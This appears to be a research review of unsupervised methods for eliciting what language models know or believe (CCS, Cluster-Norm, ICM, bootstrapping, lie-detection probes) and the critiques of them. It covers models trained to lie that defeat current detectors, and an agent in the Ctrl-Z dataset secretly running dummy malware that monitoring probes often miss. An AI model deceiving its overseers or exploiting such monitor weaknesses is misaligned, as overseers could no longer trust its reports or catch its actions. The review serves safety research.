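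Mallen and colleagues list other reasons for caution. Their extra training changed the models only slightly, but it probably overwrote some natural mechanisms, and the models' representations of the two characters did not have to compete for space with much other knowledge. They think it implausible that a natural model contains, in most contexts, a readable record of what, say, Jennifer Aniston believes. They also did not test a model that always relies on something other than truth, where the difference shows only on questions people can't check, as could be the case with a deceptive system.

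A more natural test would use models that withhold or distort information for reasons unrelated to the research. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes censored Chinese models. The researchers trained truthfulness probes on them, trying ten instructions and every layer to find the best configuration. Finding the best one requires some questions with known answers, so the search does not show how to choose a probe without known answers.

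### What would change the critics' minds

Farquhar and colleagues named three findings that would make them substantially more hopeful about unsupervised methods based on consistency:

- evidence from a model's internal mechanisms that it encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge
- an unsupervised loss whose logic gives a strong reason to expect that it will find the model's own knowledge
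- an objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is among the features that a method has found

By late 2026, researchers had made some progress in understanding how models encode characters' beliefs, but they had not clearly established any of the three findings.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, come closest to the finding about encoding. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical figures and archetypes, and tested it on statements that are false today but that the character would have believed. For Darwin, one such statement was that a luminiferous aether exists. They measured how far each method moved these statements on a supervised truth probe, scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also had the model assert the statements and then challenged it.

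Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers made the model play the character convincingly, but it moved the false statements by only 0.05, and the model defended them only 14% of the time. A more thorough method, Open Character Training, moved them by 0.12, and the model defended them 62% of the time. The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material makes a model behave badly across many subjects. Training on bad medical advice moved statements that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28.

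Ordinary role-play left the truth direction mostly intact. The direction that separated what a character would believe from what the character would reject was almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. The DeepMind team had doubted this kind of separation. But the evidence comes from supervised probes and doesn't explain the mechanism, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is. Their characters also know much less than the model, whereas the hard case in the simulated-agents argument is a character who knows as much as the model does.

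Results are less reassuring when a model writes the false statements itself. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 answers from three models playing either a helpful assistant or one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, most existing probes separated true from false answers with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But in that test, all the false answers followed character prompts and all the true ones the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the prompt.

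The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt. One probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44, so both ranked false answers above true ones more often than not. Further tests suggested that many of the probes tracked whether an answer followed instructions or was likely in context. A new supervised probe, whose training data included cases where the instructions called for a false answer, reached 0.98.

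That probe shows that truth remained readable while the model was in character, as it had in the quirky models. But the researchers found the probe by identifying confounders one at a time and using labels to separate each from truth, and they expect that more remain. On Gemma 4, one older probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for specific confounders but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

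Training a model to lie makes detection harder still. In *Did You Lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving trained 13 reasoning models to lie and checked their written reasoning for evidence of what they believed. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, four detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie. On the 13 trained models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities performed much worse. A judge that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 82%, partly because the researchers had selected for beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. The institute concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

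Researchers looking for a better loss, including Wen and colleagues, have developed methods that match human labels on some tasks. Accuracy on questions with known answers is useful, but it doesn't provide the conceptual argument the DeepMind team asked for, because a simulated expert could give the same answers.

The remaining finding requires a definition of the model's own knowledge that researchers can check. Von Klinski and colleagues use "default belief", the answer that the ordinary assistant gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They test this by sampling five answers to each question. The definition is objective, but it assumes that the model answers honestly by default, which a method for eliciting latent knowledge is supposed to check. They also discarded every question that the assistant answered incorrectly, which are the questions that could have shown whether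 a probe follows the model's belief or the truth.

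## Whether later unsupervised methods escape the problem

In their 2023 critique, Farquhar and colleagues predicted that other unsupervised methods based on a consistency property of knowledge would probably have similar problems to CCS. They expected that more sophisticated methods would also confuse the model's knowledge with its simulations of someone else's. Researchers have since tried to repair the CCS probe, and in 2025 a team that included Burns replaced it with a search for a coherent set of labels. On standard datasets, that search performed nearly as well as training on correct labels. But no unsupervised method that researchers tested was reliable on datasets built to include some of the difficulties of real use.

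### Agreement between paraphrases

In spring 2023, a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere worked on a successor to CCS called VINC-S, short for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. It builds on the observation that PCA on contrast pairs rewards both large scores and opposite scores. VINC-S weights these two rewards separately and adds two new terms.

Write u for the score that a direction w gives to a statement and v for the score it gives to the negation, each averaged over several paraphrases. Up to constant factors, VINC-S looks for the w of fixed length that maximises:

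α [Var(u) + Var(v)] − 2γ Cov(u, v) − βS + σG²

S measures how much the scores vary between paraphrases of the same text. G is the gap between the average scores of true and false statements, and computing it requires some labels. The researcher chooses the weights α, β, γ and σ in advance and can leave out the labels by setting σ to zero.

The paraphrase term is based on the idea that someone who believes that cats are mammals should also believe that a cat is a kind of mammal. It barely penalizes a direction that scores the two sentences 1.1 and 0.9, but heavily penalizes one that scores them 3 and −1, although both pairs average 1.

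Every term is quadratic in w, so the expression can be written as wᵀAw for some symmetric matrix A. The best w is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue, which a standard routine can compute directly. This removes the random starting points that made CCS find different features in different runs. The sign of w is still ambiguous because w and −w give the same value, so the team used labelled examples to choose between them.

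Using the quirky models, the team trained VINC-S on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones. These AUROCs are averages over all layers, with the paraphrases set in a uniform frame.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Difference between the true and false averages (labels only) | 0.630 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 0.611 |

The differences are small, and the team called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful. Paraphrase agreement might have helped slightly. The variance term turned out to be important, although the team had suspected it was useless because it had no principled justification. The negation consistency term hurt performance when averaged over all layers. This counts against the idea behind CCS, but the test was not ideal because the probes read activations at a position that the fine-tuning of the quirky models had not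 covered.

Paraphrase agreement could not have solved the distractor problem. Alice's opinion on whether a film review is positive stays the same however the question is worded, so a probe for her opinion passes this test as easily as a probe for the truth.

The same applies to the repair in the workshop paper by Bashkansky and colleagues, which used the logic of "and" to settle the probe's sign without labels. Alice's opinions follow that logic too, so the logic can settle the sign without showing whose opinions the probe tracks. The paper also compared CCS with early-exit baselines, which take the model's answer from an intermediate layer, to see where CCS adds something.

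### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues dealt with distractors directly. In the "Banana" experiment, the original normalisation left behind a combination of the added word and the label, and the probes found that combination. Their method, Cluster-Norm, tries to remove it in three steps:

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair.
2. Sort the pairs into clusters by these averages. The algorithm, HDBSCAN, does not need to know the number of clusters in advance.
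3. Within each cluster, normalise the "positive" texts and the "negative" texts separately.

Suppose an activation holds four numbers. The first three encode the added word, the label, and the exclusive-or of the two. The fourth is 1 if the label is right for the review and −1 if it is wrong. Also suppose each added word appears equally often with positive and negative reviews.

| Review and end of the text | Activation | Original normalisation | Cluster-Norm |
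|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review, "positive. Banana" | (1, 1, −1, 1) | (1, 0, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Positive review, "negative. Banana" | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, 0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, −1) |
| Negative review, "positive. Shed" | (−1, 1, 1, −1) | (−1, 0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, −1) |
| Negative review, "negative. Shed" | (−1, −1, −1, 1) | (−1, 0, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

The average of each "Banana" pair is (1, 0, 0, 0) and that of each "Shed" pair is (−1, 0, 0, 0), so the clusters separate the two words. Inside the "Banana" cluster, every "positive" text has the same exclusive-or, so subtracting the mean removes it. The fourth number remains because it varies within the cluster.

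On Mistral-7B, this worked well against random words and partly against Alice's stated opinion. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on the reviews' sentiment.

| Distractor | CCS | CCS with Cluster-Norm | PCA | PCA with Cluster-Norm | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Laurito and colleagues did not claim to have solved the wider problem. When they compared three wordings of the same questions about common misconceptions, CCS scored 66%, 73% and 76% with the original normalisation and 65%, 74% and 76% with theirs. Their normalisation made little difference because there was no distractor to remove, and the method cannot tell the model's knowledge from that of a character the model simulates.

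Cluster-Norm also assumes that the average of a pair carries no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues thought this held in practice but wanted more research on it. The assumption could fail with film reviews, since a model may represent the tone of a review regardless of which label follows. The clusters might then separate favorable reviews from unfavorable ones. "Positive" would be right for every review in the favorable cluster, and subtracting that cluster's mean would erase the answer along with the distractor.

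Canavan and colleagues later tried Cluster-Norm on mathematics problems in which a professor endorsed one of two solutions, and it did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA. One possible reason is that the pairs did not form clear clusters, since the professor gave a different number for each problem, whereas Alice always gave one of two words.

### Searching for labels instead of a direction

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for a set of true-or-false labels that make sense together according to a pretrained model, one trained only to predict text. It does this without a probe and without using the model's activations. The researchers then fine-tune the model on those labels or put them into its prompt as worked examples.

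ICM scores a labelled dataset D on two properties. The first is mutual predictability, which is how well the model can guess each label from all the others:

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

Here xᵢ is an example, such as a question with a proposed answer, and yᵢ is its label. To compute one term of the sum, the researchers show the model the other examples with their labels and read off the probability it gives to yᵢ. The second property is logical consistency. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum both labelled true. The overall score is:

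U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

The weight α starts at 50. The table uses invented probabilities for three claims, "5 + 5 = 8", "3 + 4 = 7" and "5 + 5 = 10". The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

| Labels for the three claims | Probability of each label given the other two | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, True | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | −0.32 | 0 | −15.8 |
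| True, True, False | 0.30, 0.60, 0.30 | −2.92 | 0 | −145.9 |
| True, True, True | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | −0.15 | 2 | −9.7 |

The correct labelling scores much higher than the second, because no simple arithmetic rule would make 8 right and 10 wrong. But labelling everything true scores highest, since a model that has seen only "True" assigns high probability to another "True". Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them as it assigns labels.

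The number of possible labellings doubles with every example, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick an example, which may already have a label, favouring unlabelled ones that are logically related to labelled ones.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, compare the consistent ways of labelling the two examples involved and keep the one with the highest score.
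5. Accept the change if U(D) rises. If it falls by an amount d, accept the change with probability exp(−d/T).

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls during the search. With the published settings, the search accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time at the first step and 2% of the time at the thousandth. Early mistakes are therefore easy to undo. Even when the researchers deliberately set every initial label wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately.

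Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as the answer to the objection that many prominent features satisfy the consistency rule, and it partly succeeds. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any set of answers can have a perfect CCS loss, but a random set of labels would score badly under ICM because the model could not predict one label from the rest.

However, the labels could also follow Alice's opinions. If each prompt gives her view and the labels always match it, a capable model will learn the pattern and confidently predict the next label. Mutual predictability therefore requires the labels to express some concept the model can infer, but that concept need not be truth.

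*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes ICM and related methods in similar terms. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, so the most coherent labels are those with the shortest description under that model. It argues that a pretrained model gives the tightest worst-case guarantee of the priors available in practice. But a popular misconception may also have a short description under a model that learned from human writing.

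### Results close to those of correct labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three main tasks. On GSM8K, the model judged proposed solutions to school mathematics problems. On TruthfulQA, it judged answers to questions that attract misconceptions. On Alpaca, it judged which of two replies to a user was more helpful and harmless. In a fourth task, it judged which of two blog posts a man had written, which models do much better than people. The researchers chose the task for that reason. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for TruthfulQA and Alpaca.

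The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The reference column shows accuracy after training on the datasets' correct labels, except for Alpaca, where the training labels came from individual human raters.

| Task | Reference labels | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
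| Author's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 | not reported |

Five human annotators scored about 60% on the gender task, so ICM elicited an ability that human labels could not have taught. The researchers at first suspected an error because the results looked too good. They repeated the experiments on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and one of them independently replicated the findings with another model and different code.

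The gap between ICM and CCS overstates the advantage of ICM's objective. The ICM result comes from fine-tuning a whole model on ICM's labels, while CCS trained a linear probe on fixed activations, and the comparison does not include a supervised linear probe. However, the comparison also favored CCS by using test labels to choose its best layer and the better sign.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM's labels to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then trained a chat assistant to earn high scores. In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, they reported that their reward model scored 75.0% on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels. The assistant, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, won 60% of comparisons against its human-supervised counterpart. Both were far behind the Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had released, which had been trained for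 much longer and won 92% of comparisons against the same counterpart.

The revised paper repeats the experiment with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, and the advantage disappears. A reward model built for Claude 4 Opus scored the two assistants equally on average, with the unsupervised one higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The unsupervised reward model did worse on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels, though it beat one trained on 512. The comparison of assistants therefore shows that unsupervised labels can produce an assistant that another reward model scores about as highly as its counterpart. This is useful for developers, but it does not test honesty.

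ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent for the model. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with a task they designed to be impossible. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, since nothing connects poetic quality with the sun. The original version also had to fit many examples into one prompt, which ruled out long texts. The revised version avoids this limit by fine-tuning on part of the data and relabelling the rest.

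A person must still write the task description and, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, check that the model interprets it as intended.

### How much a simpler method achieves

Early critics of CCS asked how much of its accuracy came from its new loss. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues asked the same about ICM in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026). Roger is an author of both this study and the revised ICM paper.

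The main alternative was bootstrapping, in which the model first labels some examples with no help. A few of these labeled examples, half "True" and half "False", then go into the prompt while the model labels another batch, and the process repeats. The researchers combined this with a consistency rule. For a mathematics problem, for instance, the rule marks as true only the solution the model is most confident in and any others that reach the same number. Unlike ICM, bootstrapping does not search for the labels with the highest mutual predictability, although each round may raise it indirectly.

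The table gives the share of the gap between the untrained model and training on correct labels that each method closed, across datasets.

| Method | Labels used as examples in the prompt | Labels used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Random labels do surprisingly well because the examples show the model the kind of task and the form the answer should take. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy to within one point of what correct labels achieved. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with correct ones.

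This makes ICM's near-perfect results less impressive, since a random labelling contains no knowledge. It also suggests these datasets mostly test whether a model has understood the task. When the researchers increased the training set for GSM8K and Alpaca from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, and most gained nothing or collapsed to near chance.

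According to Shrivastava and colleagues, ICM's consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the correct labels, because it required answers with the same correct label to receive the same predicted label. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host a national government, and four of its proposed answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. Under the rule, all four must be labelled true or all four false. Since at most one can be true, they must all be false, which can be inferred without any knowledge of the cities. ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA may therefore be partly due to information leaked from the correct labels.

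Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results on Alpaca or the gender task with the released code, although the ICM team confirmed that the settings were right. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256 examples. Without correct labels, a researcher would have no way to know when accuracy had peaked and the search should stop.

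ICM also required a lot of computation. Checking each new label means predicting all the existing ones again, so labelling n examples takes at least about n²/2 runs of the model. That is roughly 33,000 runs for 256 examples and 3.3 million for 2,560. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, ICM took hours to label 256 examples on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

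In a comment under the forum version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher mentoring the follow-up work reported that applying ICM's idea to linear probes gave nearly perfect results on most datasets. The follow-up found that CCS did about as well as these probes. The commenter thought this made sense, because both methods look for a direction that separates the examples by a wide margin. After the follow-up, the commenter was more sceptical that mutual predictability was essential to ICM. These results suggest that success on standard datasets depends less on the exact objective than on whether the right answer is prominent.

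### Tests with other prominent features

Shrivastava and colleagues pointed out that they had run their tests under ideal conditions. The training sets were roughly balanced, nothing was more prominent than the right answer, and every question had a right answer. Canavan and colleagues, whose team included several of the same people, removed these conditions one at a time.

They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models and did not let them reason in writing before answering. The methods fell into three groups:

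- Prompting methods asked the model directly, with no examples, with randomly labelled examples or with bootstrapped ones.
- Unsupervised probes included CCS and PCA, with an untrained random probe for comparison.
- Easy-to-hard generalisation trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it would work on harder questions.

The team did not run ICM because bootstrapping finds labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. They helped the unsupervised probes by choosing the layer where CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K problems and by using labels to set the sign.

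In the first test, the 8-billion-parameter model was shown a GSM8K problem with one right and one wrong solution and asked which was more correct. An irrelevant feature was then added to one of the solutions, chosen at random.

| Added feature | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with the solution | Most methods lose more than 10 points |
| The solution has extra punctuation | Most methods stay within 5 points |
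| The solution is in the past or future tense | Most methods stay within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues think the professor's agreement matters most because it is the most prominent of the three features to the model. The result fits the pattern from 2023 and extends it from CCS and its relatives to prompting and to probes trained on easy labelled questions. But a method could again succeed by detecting repetition, because the prompt states the professor's answer as a number that matches one of the solutions, so the result does not show that the methods found the professor's beliefs. The small effects of punctuation and tense show that an arbitrary regularity in the data is not enough to mislead these methods.

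The other datasets already contained competing features. LIAR consists of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched leaning better than correctness. When the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct, the same was true of every method except the ensembles of PCA probes.

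The result was similar for comments on news articles. The task was to judge whether a comment was sexually explicit, but every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched whether the comment was toxic about as well as, or better than, whether it was explicit.

LIAR is an imperfect test of whether a method misses what a model knows. An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many politicians' claims were correct, though it can often recognise their politics from the wording. GSM8K is a cleaner test because the same methods did better on the same problems without the professor.

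### Training sets with few examples of one kind

People trying to detect dangerous behaviour usually have many harmless examples and few or no harmful ones. Canavan and colleagues simulated this imbalance by varying the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training set from 0% to 100%, while testing on both correct and incorrect solutions.

In theory, CCS and PCA should fail when the training solutions are all right or all wrong, because subtracting the group means then removes the difference between truth and falsehood. Both methods did become significantly worse when every solution was right, but when every solution was wrong, they did as well as on a balanced set, or better.

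The researchers called this surprising and did not explain it. The model may represent some wrong solutions as much more wrong than others, which would leave some variation along the truth direction after the mean is removed. Correct solutions might vary less. Whatever its cause, the asymmetry is a problem for monitoring AI systems. If the probe has to label harmless commands as safe, a mostly harmless training set resembles the case that failed.

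A more realistic test used Ctrl-Z, a dataset of command sequences in which an AI agent either carried out a computing task or secretly downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on easy labelled questions exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. That probe, which does not use the Ctrl-Z training set, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

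In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the study, Canavan and colleagues note that results were already poor with a balanced set, because of prominent features such as answer length. Ctrl-Z therefore combines imbalance with prominent features, and its results do not show how much harm imbalance does alone.

### Questions without a right answer

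A good method should report uncertainty when a question has no answer that a model could know. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and gave them to the 70-billion-parameter Llama. They wanted correct solutions to score high, incorrect ones to score low and the value judgements to fall in between.

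They measured this with relative confidence, the share of the variation in all scores that comes from variation among the mathematics scores:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μG − μP)²]

G stands for the mathematics scores and P stands for the political scores, while μG and μP are their averages. These invented cases show how the measure behaves.

| Case | Var(G) | Var(P) | Gap between the averages | Relative confidence |
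|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident on mathematics, unsure on politics | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 94% |
| Equally confident on both | 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| Separates mathematics from politics | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5% |

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics problems, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60%. CCS mainly learned to separate the mathematics problems from the political statements. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct.

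The researchers acknowledge that the first failure is partly an artefact, because nobody would normally mix two such different kinds of text. The second is more worrying because bootstrapping, which feeds the model's guesses back into its prompt, produced confident and coherent labels for questions that have no correct labels. A method that rewards coherence has no obvious way to avoid this.

### Two partial remedies

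Canavan and colleagues tried to improve the probes in two ways. First, they combined 128 or 256 probes into an ensemble, using either random probes or principal components, hoping that at least some would track the right feature. In one version, they added each probe unchanged if it agreed with the existing members on most examples, and reversed its sign if it did not. Second, they combined unsupervised training with easy labelled questions, either by adding a supervised loss to the CCS loss or by giving more weight to ensemble members that did well on those questions.

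Both helped in some tests. Only ensembles of PCA probes avoided following political leaning on LIAR, but they still followed toxicity on the news comments. No combination was reliable across the three kinds of difficulty. A feature prominent enough to mislead one probe will probably mislead many, so an ensemble that decides by agreement may not correct the error.

Easy labels, such as which of two numbers is larger, have a different problem. People know the answers too, so these labels cannot rule out a human simulator.

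### The 2023 prediction and failures without labels

The first part of the prediction by Farquhar and colleagues has held up well. CCS, PCA and bootstrapped prompting all lost accuracy when something else was more prominent than the right answer, even though bootstrapping works on labels and does not use the CCS loss. Cluster-Norm can remove some distractors, which the prediction did not rule out, but it did not succeed in the professor case. The evidence on ICM is indirect, because Canavan and colleagues tested only a related method that needs less compute. Both methods use the model's own guesses to guide further labels, so ICM would probably have similar trouble, but this has not been tested.

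The failures of probes trained on easy labelled questions suggest that the problem extends beyond what Farquhar and colleagues' argument about consistency covers. It affects any method that must work on questions for which it has no labels, even if it has labels for others.

Researchers have done less to test the second part of the prediction, about simulated knowledge. None of these experiments includes a character who knows as much as the model and disagrees with it. The commenter who mentored the follow-up to ICM saw the method as aimed at the average-case version of ELK, and their hopes for it depended on whether it still worked when a model knows what people want to hear but believes something else.

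Users without correct labels may not notice such failures. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a system meant to detect AI models breaking the law in ways that people would not notice. Its developers could validate it on GSM8K, see high accuracy and deploy it, and they might not discover the problem until a catastrophe occurred. They recommend testing new methods on datasets that share the difficulties of the intended use, but warn that real tasks may contain difficulties nobody has foreseen.

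Checking for such failures by seeing whether several methods agree would have given false reassurance on LIAR. Nearly all the methods, whether they used prompts, activations or easy labelled examples, matched political leaning better than factual correctness, so much of their agreement would have been about politics.

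## How quickly researchers moved on and whether the excitement was justified

Alignment researchers lost most of their confidence in CCS within about thirteen months. Burns and colleagues posted their preprint on 7 December 2022. In January 2024, Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, concluded in a forum review of the paper and Burns's companion essay that the original method did not seem a particularly promising way to elicit knowledge from language models. Many of the people involved kept working on the same problem using other methods.

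### From the preprint to the review

Four critiques appeared in between:

- On 13 March 2023, 96 days after the preprint, Roger published *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, with the tests of random and perpendicular probes.
- On 31 May, about two and a half months later, Emmons argued that the contrast pairs account for most of the accuracy.
- On 30 June, a month after that, Levinstein and Herrmann reported CCS probes that detected the word "not".
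- On 15 December 2023, a year and eight days after the preprint, Farquhar and colleagues published their proofs and their experiments with distractors.

Chan's review followed about a month later. The first public doubts came before any of these, soon after the preprint appeared, when a blogger who had praised it wrote a second post about its weaknesses, partly in the hope of "proper calibration of hype".

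The critics and the original authors were in close contact, which probably helped the correction along. Roger thanked Burns and Ye for answering many questions. Emmons thanked Burns, Farquhar and Chan, among others, for feedback, and the DeepMind team thanked Burns, Roger, Emmons and Levinstein. The later critics knew the earlier arguments, so the four critiques are not independent. Their experiments are more independent, because Roger, the two philosophers and the DeepMind team each ran their own tests on different models.

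Formal publication lagged behind this discussion, so publication dates alone make the enthusiasm seem to have lasted much longer than it did. Burns and colleagues presented their poster at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in May 2023, about seven weeks after Roger's critique. Bashkansky and colleagues presented their improvements to CCS at a workshop that summer. In November, half a year after Emmons had argued that the loss hardly mattered, Fry and colleagues were still reporting a better setting for a replacement loss. The developers of the CCS software library submitted it to a journal six days before the DeepMind critique, and it did not come out until October 2025.

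The posts and comments that link to Burns's essay give a better idea of the timing. Only five of the 29 were written after the DeepMind critique. Two of those five are the forum's own round-ups of posts from 2022, and two are about weak-to-strong generalisation, which Burns himself had moved on to.

### The odds the DeepMind team gave

Farquhar and colleagues thought it more than 95% likely that CCS would not directly help anyone carry out an alignment strategy, and about 70% likely that unsupervised consistency-based methods in general would not. These estimates come from a poll of five of the paper's six authors, who mostly agreed on both.

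The team's own experiments support the first estimate, while the second depends much more on the argument about simulated agents, which nobody could test in 2023. The second estimate also leaves a 30% chance that some method of this kind would help directly, which could easily justify further research on a problem this important. The team said it would be excited about work on the open questions, though its members disagreed about how tractable those questions were.

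They also doubted an assumption behind the approach, that a model's beliefs obey the laws of probability. Computing coherent probabilities for many connected statements is at least NP-hard, even approximately, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. They suspected that it would be easier to build a superintelligence capable of gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else than one whose beliefs mostly obeyed those laws.

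This objection matters less for CCS than for its possible successors. CCS requires only that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, which any system can ensure by subtracting the statement's probability from one to get the negation's. The difficulty comes when researchers add rules that link many statements. Burns hoped to make the approach work in this way, by adding properties until only truth fit them all.

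The team said it had basically returned to its earlier view of eliciting latent knowledge, which was that a full solution was somewhere between "very very difficult" and "approximately impossible", and that partial solutions were hard but possible. After a year's work, the researchers no longer saw CCS as a reason for optimism, but they did not claim to have shown that the problem was harder than they had believed before CCS.

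Three years later, the first estimate looks sound, since no one has made CCS reliable enough to use. The second is harder to judge. The label search that Burns and others published in 2025 relies on coherence, and it trained a chat assistant about as well as human labels did. Some would count that as direct help. But the methods most similar to it failed when something other than the right answer was prominent, which is the kind of failure the team had in mind.

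### Where the people and the aim went

Burns moved to OpenAI and led a study of weak-to-strong generalisation, which came out on 14 December 2023, one day before the DeepMind critique. The study tested whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers can outperform the weaker model. The weaker model stands in for people who supervise a system that knows more than they do. Burns and his co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability, and the fine-tuned GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

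To get that result, they added a loss that rewards the strong model for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the teacher's labels. CCS also has a term that rewards confidence, but the more important similarity is the research approach. In January 2023 Burns had recommended making today's problem as similar as possible to the future one. He did this with CCS by giving up human labels, and at OpenAI by using labels with known flaws. The old difficulty also returned, because a strong model can learn to imitate its teacher's mistakes, as a human simulator would.

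By 2025 Burns was at Anthropic and a co-author of the label search by Wen and colleagues. So was Sam Marks, who had set out to disprove the DeepMind team's explanation of the "Banana" result and ended up confirming it. Wen and colleagues describe their algorithm as a way of eliciting skills from pretrained models, which is a more modest aim than finding out what a model believes. A developer can test whether a model grades mathematics well by using problems with known answers, but has no comparable way to test whether a model is reporting its own beliefs.

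Roger also kept working on the subject. He co-wrote the CCS library, the revised paper on the label search, and the 2026 study that tested simpler alternatives to that search. The study used random labels as a baseline, much as he had used random probes in 2023, and with both baselines, less of the results could be credited to a new objective. Emmons later joined the safety team at Google DeepMind, where Farquhar and colleagues had written their critique.

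Other researchers went back to using labels. The DeepMind team came to see supervised methods as a good starting point in many average cases. One participant in the debate about exclusive-or features liked both linear probes and contrast pairs but would "basically always use these techniques in a supervised way". Much of the later work on lie detection also uses labels, including the probes that von Klinski and colleagues stress-tested in 2026.

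The contrast pairs remained more useful than the loss after this change. Emmons had said that the pairs were the part of the 2022 paper that excited him most. In Mallen and colleagues' tests on quirky models, the pairs also improved supervised probes, which suggests that they help even when researchers have labels.

CCS has mostly become a baseline. Laurito and colleagues used it in 2024 to test their new normalisation, Wen and colleagues compared their search with it in 2025, and Canavan and colleagues included it in their 2026 tests. Researchers use methods as baselines when they are well known and easy to run, so the continued use of CCS does not mean that researchers expect it to find what a model knows.

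### What Burns had conceded at the start

Judging the early excitement requires separating what the authors claimed from what readers concluded. In the companion essay, Burns listed several things he did not think the paper had shown. The table compares five of them with later findings.

| Not shown by the paper, according to Burns in 2022 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Future models will represent truth simply even where humans do not know the answer | Still open, because nobody can score a probe on such questions |
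| Existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense | Still disputed |
| Researchers can tell what a model believes from what a human would say | Probes on Chinchilla predicted a character's stated opinion instead of the right answer |
| The method can catch a model that is actively deceptive | Detectors tested in 2026 did much worse on models that researchers had trained to lie |
| The method is ready for practical use | Results changed with the prompt and, on some datasets, with the random starting weights |

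These concessions cover most of the uses that excited people. Anyone who took the paper as a working lie detector was ignoring its first author's caveats. The paper included results for PCA from the beginning, and in its introduction Burns and colleagues wrote that the top principal component of the adjusted activations often represents truth, which is part of what Emmons later argued.

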